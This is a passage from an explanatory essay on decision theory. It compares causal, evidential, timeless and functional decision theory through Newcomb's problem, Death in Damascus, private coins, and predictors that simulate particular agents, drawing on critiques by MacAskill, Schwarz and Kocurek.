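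Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty is following to kill him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Each man must choose a station without knowing the other's choice, and each can reconstruct the other's reasoning. Morgenstern had earlier used the chase as an example of reasoning that never ends, because Moriarty can anticipate any conclusion Holmes reaches.

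Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets out at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. Holmes should then get out at Canterbury with probability 60%. Moriarty averages 0.4 × 100 = 40 points by going to Dover and 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 by stopping at Canterbury, so he gains nothing by knowing Holmes's probabilities. Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 60%. If both play this way, Holmes dies with probability 48%. In the story, Holmes gets out at Canterbury and Moriarty goes on to Dover, which is the more probable choice for each of them in this solution.

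### What Death can foresee

Death in Damascus has the same structure, apart from the $1,000 fare to Aleppo. How much tossing a coin helps depends on how much Death can predict about the toss. Suppose you stay in Damascus with probability *p* and flee otherwise.

If Death foresees the result of the toss, he meets you wherever it sends you. Your average payoff is then −$1,000 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that you stay. This is highest at *p* = 1, so you should stay, just as you would without a coin.

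If Death knows *p* but cannot foresee the result, the best he can do to catch you is to go to the likelier city. You survive when the coin sends you to the other one, so your expected value is

min(*p*, 1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

Below *p* = ½ this rises as *p* rises, because Death is in Aleppo and every extra chance of staying is an extra chance of living. Above ½ he is in Damascus, and it falls. The peak is at *p* = ½, where it is worth $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. At that point you don't need to know how Death chooses between two equally likely cities, because you average $499,500 in either case. (A later section describes a predictor whose way of breaking ties defeats an agent who randomises.)

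Death might also punish people for tossing coins. If he hunts down every coin-tosser wherever the coin sends them, your best option is again to stay in Damascus, with a payoff of $0. If he only fines them, the coin is still worth tossing if the fine is less than $499,500.

The coin therefore has to be private, meaning that you can use it but the predictor cannot foresee how it lands. Such a coin would also let a causal agent escape two of the other traps.

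| | Timeless agent without a coin | Timeless agent with a private coin |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | $0 | $499,500 |
| The Frustrater | $40 | $50 |
| Adversarial offer | $0 | at least $0.50 |

The Frustrater's two boxes hold $100 between them, so picking one at random yields $50 on average however he divided the money, which is more than the $40 in the envelope. In the adversarial offer, the seller leaves at most one box empty, so a buyer who picks at random pays $1 and gets $3 at least half the time, and the seller loses money on average. This is why Spencer and Wells, and Oesterheld and Conitzer, had to rule out coin flips that the predictor can't foresee when they set up their cases.

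### What a timeless agent needs

If a timeless agent can only output "stay" or "flee", the best figure she can find against Death is $0. To do better, she needs outputs such as "stay with probability ½". Gloria's list then has a line for every probability *p* of staying, and the line for *p* = ½ has the highest figure.

The coin must also be outside the part of her that Death can model. Her computation gives each city a probability of ½, and Death's model of it gives the same result. She tosses the coin later, and only once, in Damascus, so the model does not contain the outcome. The logical link between her computation and the model therefore lets Death predict her probabilities, but he can only guess which city the coin will select.

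In his 2010 manuscript, Yudkowsky assumes, unless he specifies otherwise, that a predictor is equally reliable about every agent, either because the agent has no coin or because the predictor has a physical model good enough to foresee how the coin will land. Any TDT verdict about coins the predictor can't foresee is therefore an extension of the manuscript, though a small one, since whether to use a coin is one more thing for the agent to choose.

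The timeless agent also has to obey the coin. Suppose it says "Aleppo", and Death tosses a coin of his own whenever he predicts that an agent is equally likely to be in either city. A causal agent thinks Death has an even chance of being in each city, so he values staying in Damascus at $500,000 and fleeing at $499,000. He ignores the coin and stays to save the fare. But he would also stay if the coin said "Damascus", so Death foresaw that he would stay either way and is in Damascus. The timeless agent notices that if her computation returned "stay" even when the coin says "Aleppo", Death would have known that she always stays. Ignoring the coin is therefore worth $0 to her and obeying it is worth $499,000, so she pays the fare and goes to Aleppo.

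A deterministic program can be as unpredictable as a coin toss, even to a predictor who has its code, if she doesn't know its seed. The seed is a starting number that a generator turns into a long irregular sequence, which is how programs usually get their random numbers. A predictor who has both the code and the seed can foresee every choice. If she has only the code, she can run the program on each possible seed and find, say, that half the seeds lead to Damascus and half to Aleppo. She then knows the program's probabilities but not the result, as does the Death who can be beaten half the time.

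The seed has to stay hidden from that particular predictor. If Andy, the uploaded man, memorised a secret number at 6 a.m., the copy that the experimenters made at 7 a.m. knows it too and will use it in the same way. He would have to take his number after the copying, from something the experimenters did not reproduce. Repeated choices can also reveal the seed. If it has only four digits, there are 10,000 possibilities, and each choice the program makes rules out about half of those that remain. After about 14 rounds, a predictor who has kept a record can usually work out the seed and predict every later choice.

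The result must be unpredictable to the predictor, not just to the agent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a "pseudo-random" coin in which the agent can detect no pattern beyond its bias, though Death knows how it will land. Many people would describe a spontaneous decision similarly. They don't know what they will do until they do it, but somebody who understood their habits might.

### Nozick's footnote

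Nozick foresaw that a private coin would cause trouble for Newcomb's problem. In the first footnote of his 1969 paper, he added a rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects you to randomise consciously, for example by tossing a coin or by deciding to take one box if the next thing you see is blue.

Without Nozick's rule, a player can do better by randomising than anyone in the original problem. Suppose the predictor foresees only probabilities and fills box B if he thinks you are more likely to take B alone. You take only B with probability 51% and both boxes otherwise. He fills B, and you average $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000 = $1,000,490. Your average gets closer to $1,000,500 as the probability gets closer to 50%, but there is no best probability, because at exactly 50% the result depends on how he settles a tie. He is also wrong about almost half of such players, which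 doesn't fit his reputation. Nozick's rule removes the incentive to randomise, which protects the record of accuracy that the problem depends on.

Yudkowsky objects that the rule makes the payoff depend on how you decide. If you take only box B because of a coin toss, you find it empty, but you would have found a million dollars in it if you had reasoned your way to the same choice. He therefore considers the original problem not decision-determined, and replaces the rule with a predictor who can foresee coin tosses.

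The objection is strongest if the only choice is which boxes to take. But elsewhere in the manuscript Yudkowsky counts anything you control as a decision, and you control whether to toss a coin. Gloria can then add tossing a coin to her list as a third option. With a perfect predictor, tossing a fair coin is worth only $500, because B is empty and she takes the $1,000 only half the time. The predictor now responds only to which of the three options she chooses, and she can choose easily. Yudkowsky's complaint still applies if the predictor punishes people for the way their minds happen to settle a close decision, which they did not choose and might not be able to change.

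### Dicing with Death

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed argued that CDT fails because a causal agent will not pay to randomise its choice. Death has predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus, and travel is free this time. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that will send you to Aleppo on heads and keep you in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether you will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. If you decline, he can foresee which city you will choose.

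Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, a dissertation in defence of CDT, reproduces Ahmed's payoffs. Survival counts as 10, and the fee is Δ.

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | −Δ | 10 − Δ | 10 − Δ | −Δ |

Let *d* be a causal agent's credence that Death is in Damascus. He values going to Aleppo at 10*d* and going to Damascus at 10 × (1 − *d*). These values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The coin gives him an even chance of avoiding Death wherever Death is, so he values tossing it at 5 − Δ. He therefore always prefers one of the cities to the coin, however small the fee. This is because the causal method holds Death's location fixed, so tossing the coin is worth the average of the two cities'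 values, less the fee, and an average can't exceed the larger value.

Gradual deliberation does not help him. When his deliberation settles, every act he might still choose must look equally good, and the coin can't look as good as both cities. Lu shows that he ends up at 50% for Aleppo, 50% for Damascus and 0% for the coin. He then gets 0, because Death has foreseen which city he will pick. People who buy the coin average 5 − Δ.

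Levinstein and Soares retell the story with a life worth $1,000 and a coin that costs $1, and the causal agent again declines to buy the coin and dies. An FDT agent values going to either city at $0, so she buys the coin. She would pay up to $500 for it, and so would an evidential agent.

### Can Death foresee an undecided mind?

Few defenders of CDT have changed their minds because of such cases. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, reports that they mostly distrust the intuitions their critics appeal to, and he thinks the dispute has reached an impasse. Causalists have also made more specific replies to Ahmed.

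One of them is that the agent can already randomise without paying the merchant. William Harper held that somebody who ends deliberation evenly divided between two cities "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device", which then picks the city. If Death cannot foresee what this device will do, the causal agent survives half the time and saves the fee. Lu adds that the agent could also toss the penny he would have paid the merchant.

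In a blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz assumes that an undecided causal agent needs some way to break the tie. He then asks what happens if Death can foresee the tie-break, the merchant's coin, both or neither.

| Death can foresee | Causal agent's average | Evidential agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| only the merchant's coin | 5 | 0 |
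| only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in the top two rows, and Schwarz counts those as counterexamples to evidential decision theory. But in those rows the causal agent has a free tie-break that Death cannot foresee, and the evidential agent apparently can't choose to use one. An evidential or timeless agent who has the option "let my own tie-break settle it", and knows that Death cannot foresee the tie-break, will choose it over the merchant's offer and average 5. The row in which Death can foresee only the tie-break is different, because there the causal agent could buy the coin and doesn't.

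Lu doubts that this row describes a possible situation, and considers two ways Death might predict your choice. He might fit statistical models to your past behaviour. But you have never met Death before, so he may learn little about this choice from your past ones, and if you had already escaped him many times, you would have little reason to think him a good predictor. Alternatively, he might simulate your thinking. According to Lu, the simulation would stop at the 50–50 resting point, because your final choice looks random even to you.

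That last step assumes that Death knows no more about you than you do. The way you break ties presumably has causes, and a simulation that includes them will break the tie as you do. It would stop at 50–50 only if it copied your arguments but not the rest of your brain, or if your brain contained a source of real chance. The case is consistent if, for example, a computer program breaks ties with a seed known to Death, and the merchant's coin is a radioactive atom that nobody can predict.

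The coin is worth buying even if Death predicts only slightly better than chance. Suppose he can foresee tie-breaks only 60% of the time. An undecided agent then survives 40% of the time and averages 4. The coin is therefore worth any fee less than 1, a tenth of the value of a life, but the causal agent still won't pay anything for it.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks. A goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced, and your coach has given you a gadget that makes you kick left or right at random but leaves a small scar. In one match, the keeper watches your muscles and face as you kick. You should use the gadget, and a causal agent would, because it removes the signs the keeper relies on. In the other match, the keeper decides which way to dive as soon as you step onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would then give you a scar and no advantage, and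 that people want to buy Ahmed's coin because they confuse Death with the keeper who is still watching.

Most people probably do feel less inclined to use the gadget in the second match, but they may also doubt that a keeper with his eyes closed would save many penalties. If he does save 99% of them, players who choose a side themselves score 1% of their kicks, while those who use the gadget score half. A kicker who accepts those figures has a strong reason to put up with the scar, even though the keeper has already chosen his side. If she doesn't accept them, we can't conclude anything from the example about Death, whose record Ahmed asks us to take as given.

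Lu concedes that CDT will do badly if the case is genuine and the agent has no free way to randomise. But Lu blames the situation, as one might blame a demon who punishes anybody who reasons as a causal decision theorist. This comparison is hard to accept, because Death treats everybody who buys the coin alike, and the merchant charges a causal agent the same price as anyone else.

### A choice with no resting point

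Schwarz offers a better defence of the row in which the causal agent gets 0. He points out that in Skyrms's model of deliberation, you compare each act with your present state of indecision. Normally that state is worth the average of the acts you are undecided between. But if Death foresees how you will break the tie, being undecided means certain death and is worth 0, while going to either city looks worth 5. Deliberation therefore does not settle on an even division between the cities, and CDT does not recommend it.

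Buying the coin is not stable either. If you are sure you will toss it, you think Death is equally likely to be in either city, because he could not foresee the result. Going straight to Aleppo is then worth 5 to you, while tossing is worth only 5 − Δ. Nothing else is stable, so CDT permits no choice. Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward".

He tries to make the case for randomising less obvious by supposing that the merchant takes your arms in exchange. If you are confident that you will accept, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival with your arms intact. But you get that even chance only if Death expects you to toss the coin and you then don't. In this case Death can foresee that you will change your mind, so he will be in Aleppo when you arrive. The timeless agent gives up her arms if she prefers an even chance of living without them to certain death.

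Schwarz suggests that when no choice is stable, decision theory might give no answer, or it might need an extra rule. One possible rule ranks the unstable states by how well you can expect to do while you are in them, and he notes that deciding to toss the coin then comes out best. This gives causalists the right answer, but it does so by judging each decision by how Death will have responded to it, which is how an evidential or timeless agent would have compared them from the start.

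The pessimistic version of CDT from the previous section needs no such addition. Going to either city is worth about 0 at worst, while tossing the coin is worth 5 − Δ wherever Death is, so the pessimistic agent buys the coin. Levinstein and Soares present the coin as a counterexample to Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT, and say that some other version might recommend buying it.

### Equilibrium CDT and FDT

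Causal agents who deliberate to a resting point already take some account of the link between their choice and Death's. Stuart Armstrong compares them with FDT agents in the post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one easy step*, and argues that they use the link only halfway. He values a life at $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo at $1, a thousandth of the earlier figures, so the earlier probabilities still apply. If the agent flees with probability *x* and Death is in Aleppo with probability *y*, independently of the agent's final move, the expected value is

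$1,000 × [*x*(1 − *y*) + (1 − *x*)*y*] − $1 × *x*

The causal agent asks how this changes with *x* while *y* stays fixed. The rate of change is 999 − 2,000*y*, which is zero at *y* = 999/2,000. He uses the fact that Death predicts him only at the next step, where he sets *x* equal to *y*, and so he flees with probability 999/2,000. An FDT agent who knows that Death foresees her exact move never uses the formula, because Death's position isn't independent of hers. She stays in Damascus as before.

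Armstrong then describes a weaker opponent, Average Death, who knows the agent's probabilities and chooses his own city by an independent draw with the same probabilities. The formula is correct for this opponent. An FDT agent sets *y* = *x* before looking for the best *x*, so the formula becomes 2,000*x*(1 − *x*) − *x*, which is highest at *x* = 1,999/4,000. The causal agent still flees with probability 999/2,000, as he does against the stronger opponent, even though that opponent always kills him and Average Death kills him only about half the time.

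His mistake costs almost nothing against Average Death when the fare is $1. If the fare is $200, he flees 40% of the time and averages $400, while the FDT agent flees 45% of the time and averages $405. He flees too rarely because he overlooks that a higher *x* makes Average Death more likely to be in Aleppo. This makes it safer to stay in Damascus, which the agent does more often than not.

To turn the causal agent into an FDT agent, Armstrong adds a step that should make no causal difference. Instead of picking a city, the agent names a number *X* between 0 and 1. A random process draws another number *Z*, and the agent goes to Aleppo if *Z* is less than *X*. Death foresees both numbers. When the agent considers naming a particular *x*, Armstrong has him update his beliefs about Death so that Death is always in the same city as he is. Every *x* then leads to certain death, and the best choice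 is *X* = 0, which keeps him in Damascus. Average Death requires a further step, in which the agent chooses how likely he is to name each number. Armstrong concludes that equilibrium CDT gives different advice when causally irrelevant details change, and that it is a partial version of FDT.

A strict causalist can refuse to take the extra step. Death made his prediction before the agent named a number, so the causalist will hold Death's location fixed while he compares values of *X*, just as he did when he compared cities. The formula then gives him the same resting point as before. Armstrong anticipates this objection and answers that equilibrium CDT has already compromised its causal principles by letting the agent learn about Death from his own inclinations. Joyce would call that ordinary use of evidence, since the agent still evaluates each act by its effects. But Joyce would have to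 accept, as Armstrong points out, that the agent may know for certain that Death has foreseen *Z* as well as *X* and still be unable to use this knowledge even to save the fare.

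## Predictors that simulate a timeless agent and reward everyone else

Death and the burglar's guard predict the person they are dealing with. A predictor could instead simulate one particular timeless agent and use the result to set up a game for whoever plays next. Critics of TDT have devised two such games, and in both the timeless agent wins less money than people who follow other theories.

### Newcomb's boxes, filled by a simulation

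You face the boxes of Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in box A. Before you came in, the predictor simulated a TDT agent playing the same game. She put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only B, and left B empty if it took both. She is always truthful and tells you everything except what the simulated agent did.

If you follow TDT, you and the simulated agent run the same computation on the same input, so you will make the same choice. You therefore take only B, because B is then full and you get $1,000,000, whereas if you took both boxes, B would be empty and you would get $1,000.

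If you follow CDT, you can work through the timeless agent's reasoning and conclude that the simulated agent took only B, so box B is full. Your choice doesn't affect what the simulated agent did, so you take both boxes and get $1,001,000. An evidential agent does the same, because he already knows that B is full and his choice gives him no new evidence.

The gap can be much wider than $1,000. If box A holds $900,000, the timeless agent still takes only B, since taking both would leave her with $900,000. Everyone else gets $1,900,000.

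An honest predictor faces a small difficulty, because the simulated agent has to hear the same speech as you, and the claim that a simulation has already taken place is false when the simulated agent hears it. She can avoid the lie by telling each player that either she has already run the simulation or the player is the simulation. If she gives the simulated agent different information instead, the puzzle disappears, because a timeless agent that knows it is the real player can work out what the simulated one did and take both boxes.

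Some defenders of FDT argue from this uncertainty that you might be the simulation, in which case your choice will determine what goes in the box. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* rejects the argument because a person knows that she is conscious, and we can stipulate that the simulated algorithm isn't. But TDT doesn't need this argument. Even if Andy, the uploaded man, were sure that he was the original, he would still have to choose as his copy did.

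### Ten boxes

In the other game, the predictor shows you ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and lets you take one. She first simulated a TDT agent playing this game many times to find out how likely it was to take each box. She then put the money in the box it was least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered one if several tied.

The ten probabilities add up to 100%, so the smallest can't be more than 10%. The money is always in the box with the smallest probability, so that probability is the timeless agent's chance of winning. She does best by taking each box with probability 10%. All ten boxes then tie, the money is in box 1, and she wins an average of $100,000.

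Everybody else can do the same calculation, take box 1, and win every time. With 100 boxes, the timeless agent's chance of winning falls to 1%, while theirs is still 100%.

She also knows that the money is in box 1, but she can't use this. If her computation returned "box 1", the simulated agent would have taken box 1 every time and the money would be in box 2. Her best option is to choose at random in a way the predictor can't foresee, but everyone else can work out from the predictor's rule for ties which box has the money. If the predictor chose at random among tied boxes, every player would have a 10% chance.

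The timeless agent could mislead the others by choosing box 7 with very slightly lower probability than each of the other boxes. The money would then be in box 7, and people who took box 1 would get nothing. But anyone who could compute the agent's probabilities precisely enough would take box 7.

The result is different if the predictor simulates you, whichever theory you follow. Suppose there are two boxes, and the predictor has put $100 in the one that your simulation didn't choose. This is the Frustrater's game without the envelope. The game is the same for followers of every theory, and nobody can do better than toss a private coin and win half the time. The timeless agent does worse than others in the ten-box game because the predictor simulates her and uses the result against her alone.

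### Does Gloria's guarantee apply?

Yudkowsky excused Quenya's loss to a predictor that punished her for her decision theory, whatever she chose. The simulation games seem different, because any two players who open the same boxes find the same money. If these games are decision-determined, TDT should do at least as well in them as any rival theory.

Yudkowsky defines the class by the mechanism that determines each agent's payoff. The only property of the agent that the mechanism may refer to is what she chooses, or will choose, in a decision she actually faces in the problem. He calls this her decision-type. The mechanism may include chance events, but it may not refer to the agent's genes, name or decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism refers to her decision-type twice, when the predictor fills the box and when she opens it.

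In such a problem, Gloria's list of payoffs is the same for everyone. Any other agent's decision-type is also on that list, and Gloria picks the entry with the best payoff, so no other agent can get more than she does on average.

The simulation games seem to meet the definition as worded. The predictor runs a fixed program, puts money in a box and pays players according to what they open, without asking which theory they follow. But Gloria's argument needs a single list of payoffs for all players, and the game with Newcomb's boxes has one list for timeless agents and another for everyone else.

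| | If she takes only B | If she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| A player who follows TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Any other player | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The top row differs because the fixed program is the timeless player's own, so if her computation returned "both", the simulated agent would have taken both too.

Yudkowsky uses an example to show why a record of past games could mislead us about this. Suppose everybody who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and everybody who took vaccine B was ill for a month. Vaccine A looks better for everyone, but the effect may depend on genotype, and people of one genotype, none of whom has tried B, might be ill from it for only a day. Similarly, everyone who has taken both boxes in the simulation game has done better than the timeless agents, but no timeless agent has taken both, and one who did would have received $1,000.

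Gloria's guarantee also looks less impressive if the predictor simulates Gloria. She knows the true list of payoffs, including what is in box B, so she takes both boxes because that is worth $1,000 more. The simulated Gloria did the same, so B is empty and she gets $1,000. No other player could get more from these boxes, as Yudkowsky promised, but she gets $999,000 less than a timeless agent whom the predictor simulates. In the ten-box game, Gloria cannot know the list. If she knew which box held the money, she would take it, and the predictor would have put the money somewhere else.

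### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares use a looser test, under which a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem where the agent's beliefs are accurate. The simulation games are unfair by this test because a causal agent's winnings depend partly on what a simulated timeless agent did.

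A causalist can make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. An evidentialist could take "depends" to mean "is evidence for" and conclude that EDT does best. Schwarz concludes that there is no independent standard of fairness by which FDT does best. This weakens the claim that FDT does best in all fair problems, although a timeless agent still collects more money than a causal one in Newcomb's problem, whether or not we call the problem fair.

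Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no decision theory, including FDT, could be best in every situation. For example, a mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to people she predicts would take both of Newcomb's boxes. They also imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It is a terrible theory, but its followers would earn the most if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else.

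The ten-box game gives a stronger version of this result, because the predictor pays people only for the box they open. She can simulate a follower of any decision theory and put the money in the box that this agent is least likely to take. Followers of that theory then win at most 10% of the time. Someone who follows another theory and can work out what the simulated agent does wins every time. So no theory can do at least as well as all its rivals in every problem.

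This also means that we learn little about a theory when its agent loses one such game. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. They suggest comparing her result with Carl's, a causal agent, in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Carl. They admit they don't know how to find the matching game in general, but it is easy for Newcomb's boxes.

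| Agent the predictor simulates | Timeless player gets | Causal player gets |
|---|---|---|
| A timeless agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A causal agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The player | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the predictor simulates a causal agent, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so B is empty for everyone. A timeless player whom the predictor simulates gets $999,000 more than a causal player whom it simulates. The causal player gets $1,001,000 only because the predictor simulated a timeless agent and filled B when that agent chose to take B alone.

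### Is the predictor singling out TDT?

Defenders of TDT have replied that the simulation games covertly discriminate against timeless agents. The predictor in effect tells these agents that the money in box B depends on their choice, and tells everyone else that she has already filled the box. The two rows of payoffs above support this reading. But the predictor can produce the same effect without singling out TDT.

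Suppose the predictor is equally likely to simulate a timeless agent or a causal one. Every player then has the same chance of facing a simulation of their own kind. The timeless player takes only B, which is full half the time, and averages $500,000. The causal player takes both boxes and averages $501,000. If the timeless player's computation returned "both", B would always be empty and the timeless player would get $1,000.

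She therefore does as well as she can, but causal agents do slightly better because the predictor fills the box for them based on what timeless agents choose. The same is true when timeless agents are only a fraction *t* of the agents the predictor might simulate. A timeless player then averages *t* × $1,000,000 by taking only B, so she should do so whenever *t* is more than 0.1%.

TDT is a method for getting as much as possible of what you want, and players in these games want money and don't care about having more than the others. A timeless player who instead hated being outdone could take both boxes out of spite. With an even mix, this would cost her $499,000 and each causal player $500,000.

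### Ways to escape the simulation

If a timeless agent knew she was going to play, she might consider turning herself into a causal agent first. This fails because the simulated agent would do the same and then take both boxes, so the real player would find B empty.

A more promising idea for the ten-box game is to add a random bit, 0 or 1, to each timeless agent's code. Agents with a 0 always take box 1, and agents with a 1 always take box 2. If the predictor simulates an agent with a 0, it never takes boxes 2 to 10, so she puts the money in box 2. If she simulates an agent with a 1, she puts it in box 1. A timeless player therefore wins whenever its bit differs from the simulated agent's, which happens half the time. Causal players who don't know the simulated agent's bit can do no better.

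The plan works only if the predictor simulates a single agent with a fixed bit. If she simulates many agents, half with each bit, boxes 1 and 2 each have a 50% chance of being chosen and the other boxes have none. She then puts the money in box 3, which every causal agent will choose but no timeless agent will.

Suppose instead that a programmer changes one trivial line of a timeless agent's code before she plays the game with Newcomb's boxes, and that the predictor has simulated the original version. If the change doesn't affect how she reasons, she reaches the same conclusion as the original and takes only B. She looks for computations that must give the same answer as hers, and these don't have to be exact copies. Some people think that she would take both boxes and win $1,001,000, which would show that the game penalizes agents for a label, but she would do so only if the change affected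 her reasoning.

To win the extra $1,000, she must notice the changed line and choose differently because of it. Her rule is "take both if the line is there, and otherwise take only B". The simulated agent has no such line, so it took only B and the box is full. This rule is good for her but risky for timeless agents in general, because any real player differs from the simulated agent in some trivial way, such as a serial number. If they all treat such differences as a reason to take both boxes, the simulated agent is likely to find a similar reason, and then B is empty. Before using the difference, the altered agent has to know whether the simulated agent would have used one like it. Yudkowsky has no general method for determining this.

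### When do two machines run the same computation?

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the link between two calculators doing the same sum from a coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting the first green would not change the color of the second.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is any fact about which computation a machine runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it displays a minus sign where ours has none and omits it where ours has one. If the sign means "positive" to its users, both calculators compute the same thing in different notation, but if it means "negative", they compute different things. MacAskill thinks the choice between these readings is arbitrary. He infers that when a predictor simulates you, whether FDT recommends taking one box or both depends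 on how her machine is read.

This example is a weaker objection than he suggests, because outputs can be logically linked without matching. On either reading, if our calculator shows 7,336, the foreign one shows −7,336. Similarly, you need to know whether a light on the predictor's machine comes on when your reasoning leads to one box, and whether she fills the box when the light comes on, but not whether the light "means" that you will take one box.

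MacAskill also has a harder version of the objection. On most accounts of computation, a physical process counts as running an algorithm if we can match its states to the algorithm's steps, and with enough ingenuity we can match almost anything to almost anything. Some part of the American economy might happen to match your way of deciding. If so, when you suppose that your algorithm returns a different answer, you must also suppose that the economy changes. A defender could require the match to hold for every input the system might receive. The two calculators would match on any sum, while an accidental match with the economy would probably fail as soon as you faced a different choice. This requirement rules out many silly cases, but it doesn't settle how closely a predictor's rough model of you must match your reasoning.

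### Predictors who rely on statistics

A predictor may not model your reasoning. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. He says that FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend both boxes. Most ways of predicting people are more like this than like simulation, so FDT would recommend both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Yet the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a reason to adopt the theory.

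The best answer is to defend the advice to take both boxes. If the predictor fills box B for every Scot, a Scot gets $1,000,000 by taking only B and $1,001,000 by taking both. Taking one box was attractive because people who predictably did so became rich, but here Scots become rich whatever they take. An evidential agent who knows that he is Scottish will also take both boxes. MacAskill replies that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. But that intuition comes from a version of the problem in which the predictor is right about nearly everyone, and this predictor will be wrong about every Scot who follows the advice.

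A prediction based only on statistics can still depend logically on what TDT recommends. Suppose most Scots take one box because they follow TDT. If TDT recommended both boxes, earlier Scots would have taken both, and the predictor would now leave B empty for Scots. So a Scot who follows TDT should take only B, even though the predictor does not model anyone's reasoning.

A real predictor might also rely mostly on nationality but notice slight signs of your intentions in your face. Yudkowsky insists that even a very slight dependence of the prediction on your decision matters. With Newcomb's payoffs, you should take only B if deciding to do so raises the probability that B is full by more than 0.1 percentage points.

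This helps with another of MacAskill's objections. Some physical process might both incline people to take one box and cause money to appear in it. If we imagine changing the process bit by bit until it becomes a genuine predictor, FDT will switch from two boxes to one at some point, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. But any rule for picking the best option can switch suddenly. A traveller who wants the cheaper of two hotels may change hotels when one price drops by a cent, though he saves almost nothing. Similarly, if the link grows stronger gradually, the two choices will have nearly equal value at the point where FDT switches. This reply is incomplete because Yudkowsky and Soares have no measure of how strong a link is, which is why MacAskill calls FDT "a promissory note".

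The difference between statistics and simulation also matters when the predictor is hostile. Suppose a guard has heard that 80% of left-handed burglars leave by the west exit, so he stands there whenever the burglar is left-handed. A left-handed timeless burglar treats the guard's position as fixed, leaves by the east exit and always escapes. If other left-handed burglars start to reason as she does, the guard's figures will change, and she will have to treat his position as depending on her computation.

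Death's appointment book can be judged in the same way. Levinstein and Soares treat Death's location as depending on the agent's algorithm as long as the book is reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the entry comes from an accurate prediction of how the agent decides. Without that addition, we would need to know which people the book is reliable about. If a clerk compiled it from travellers' habits, it could be right about most people but wrong about someone who breaks her habit after calculating what to do. If it is also right about people who do that, whichever city they choose, that is good evidence that it somehow reflects their calculations.

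### Supposing that a computation returns something else

Even when the link is clear, all but one of the outputs a timeless agent considers are impossible. Philosophers call conditionals with an impossible "if" clause counterpossibles.

Schwarz has several worries about supposing that FDT gives a different answer from the one it actually gives. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction anything follows. By that standard, if FDT recommended both boxes, B would be empty and would also contain $1,000,000. The agent's probabilities may also stop making sense, since she is certain of basic arithmetic and is supposing something it rules out. Schwarz also finds it unclear whether we may hold FDT's answers to other problems fixed when we imagine that it answers one problem differently.

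Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. But they note that mathematicians can think about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. The agent's task may also be easier than reasoning about impossibilities in general, because she only has to ask how this predictor's forecast would change if her own algorithm gave a different answer.

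Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the problem arises less often than critics think, though he follows CDT himself. In "if my decision algorithm recommended both boxes", the phrase "my decision algorithm" may refer to the particular function I actually use or to whatever function I might be using. The second reading involves nothing impossible, because I could have been a person who decides differently. Newcomb's predictor would then have examined that person and left B empty, so I should still take only B. Kocurek thinks an agent needs the impossible supposition only if she is certain that she would be using the same function whatever it returned. Few people can be that certain about how they decide, but a program that can read its own source code might be.

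Kocurek's easier reading doesn't help in the simulation game with Newcomb's boxes. The predictor has simulated a fixed program, which would have taken only B even if I had been a different sort of person, so on that reading taking both boxes looks better. A timeless agent who reasoned this way would take both, and so would the simulated agent, so she would get only $1,000. To get the $1,000,000, she has to suppose that TDT itself returns a different answer.

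Kocurek also proposes treating an impossible supposition in such cases as a change in what the agent's own terms mean, while the theorist who describes her probabilities keeps using ordinary logic. Her probabilities then obey the usual rules, which answers one of Schwarz's worries. Kocurek admits that this is not a complete theory, because which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context. A timeless agent would still need to know which ones to use when she thinks about a predictor.

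### Procreation, blackmail and a bomb

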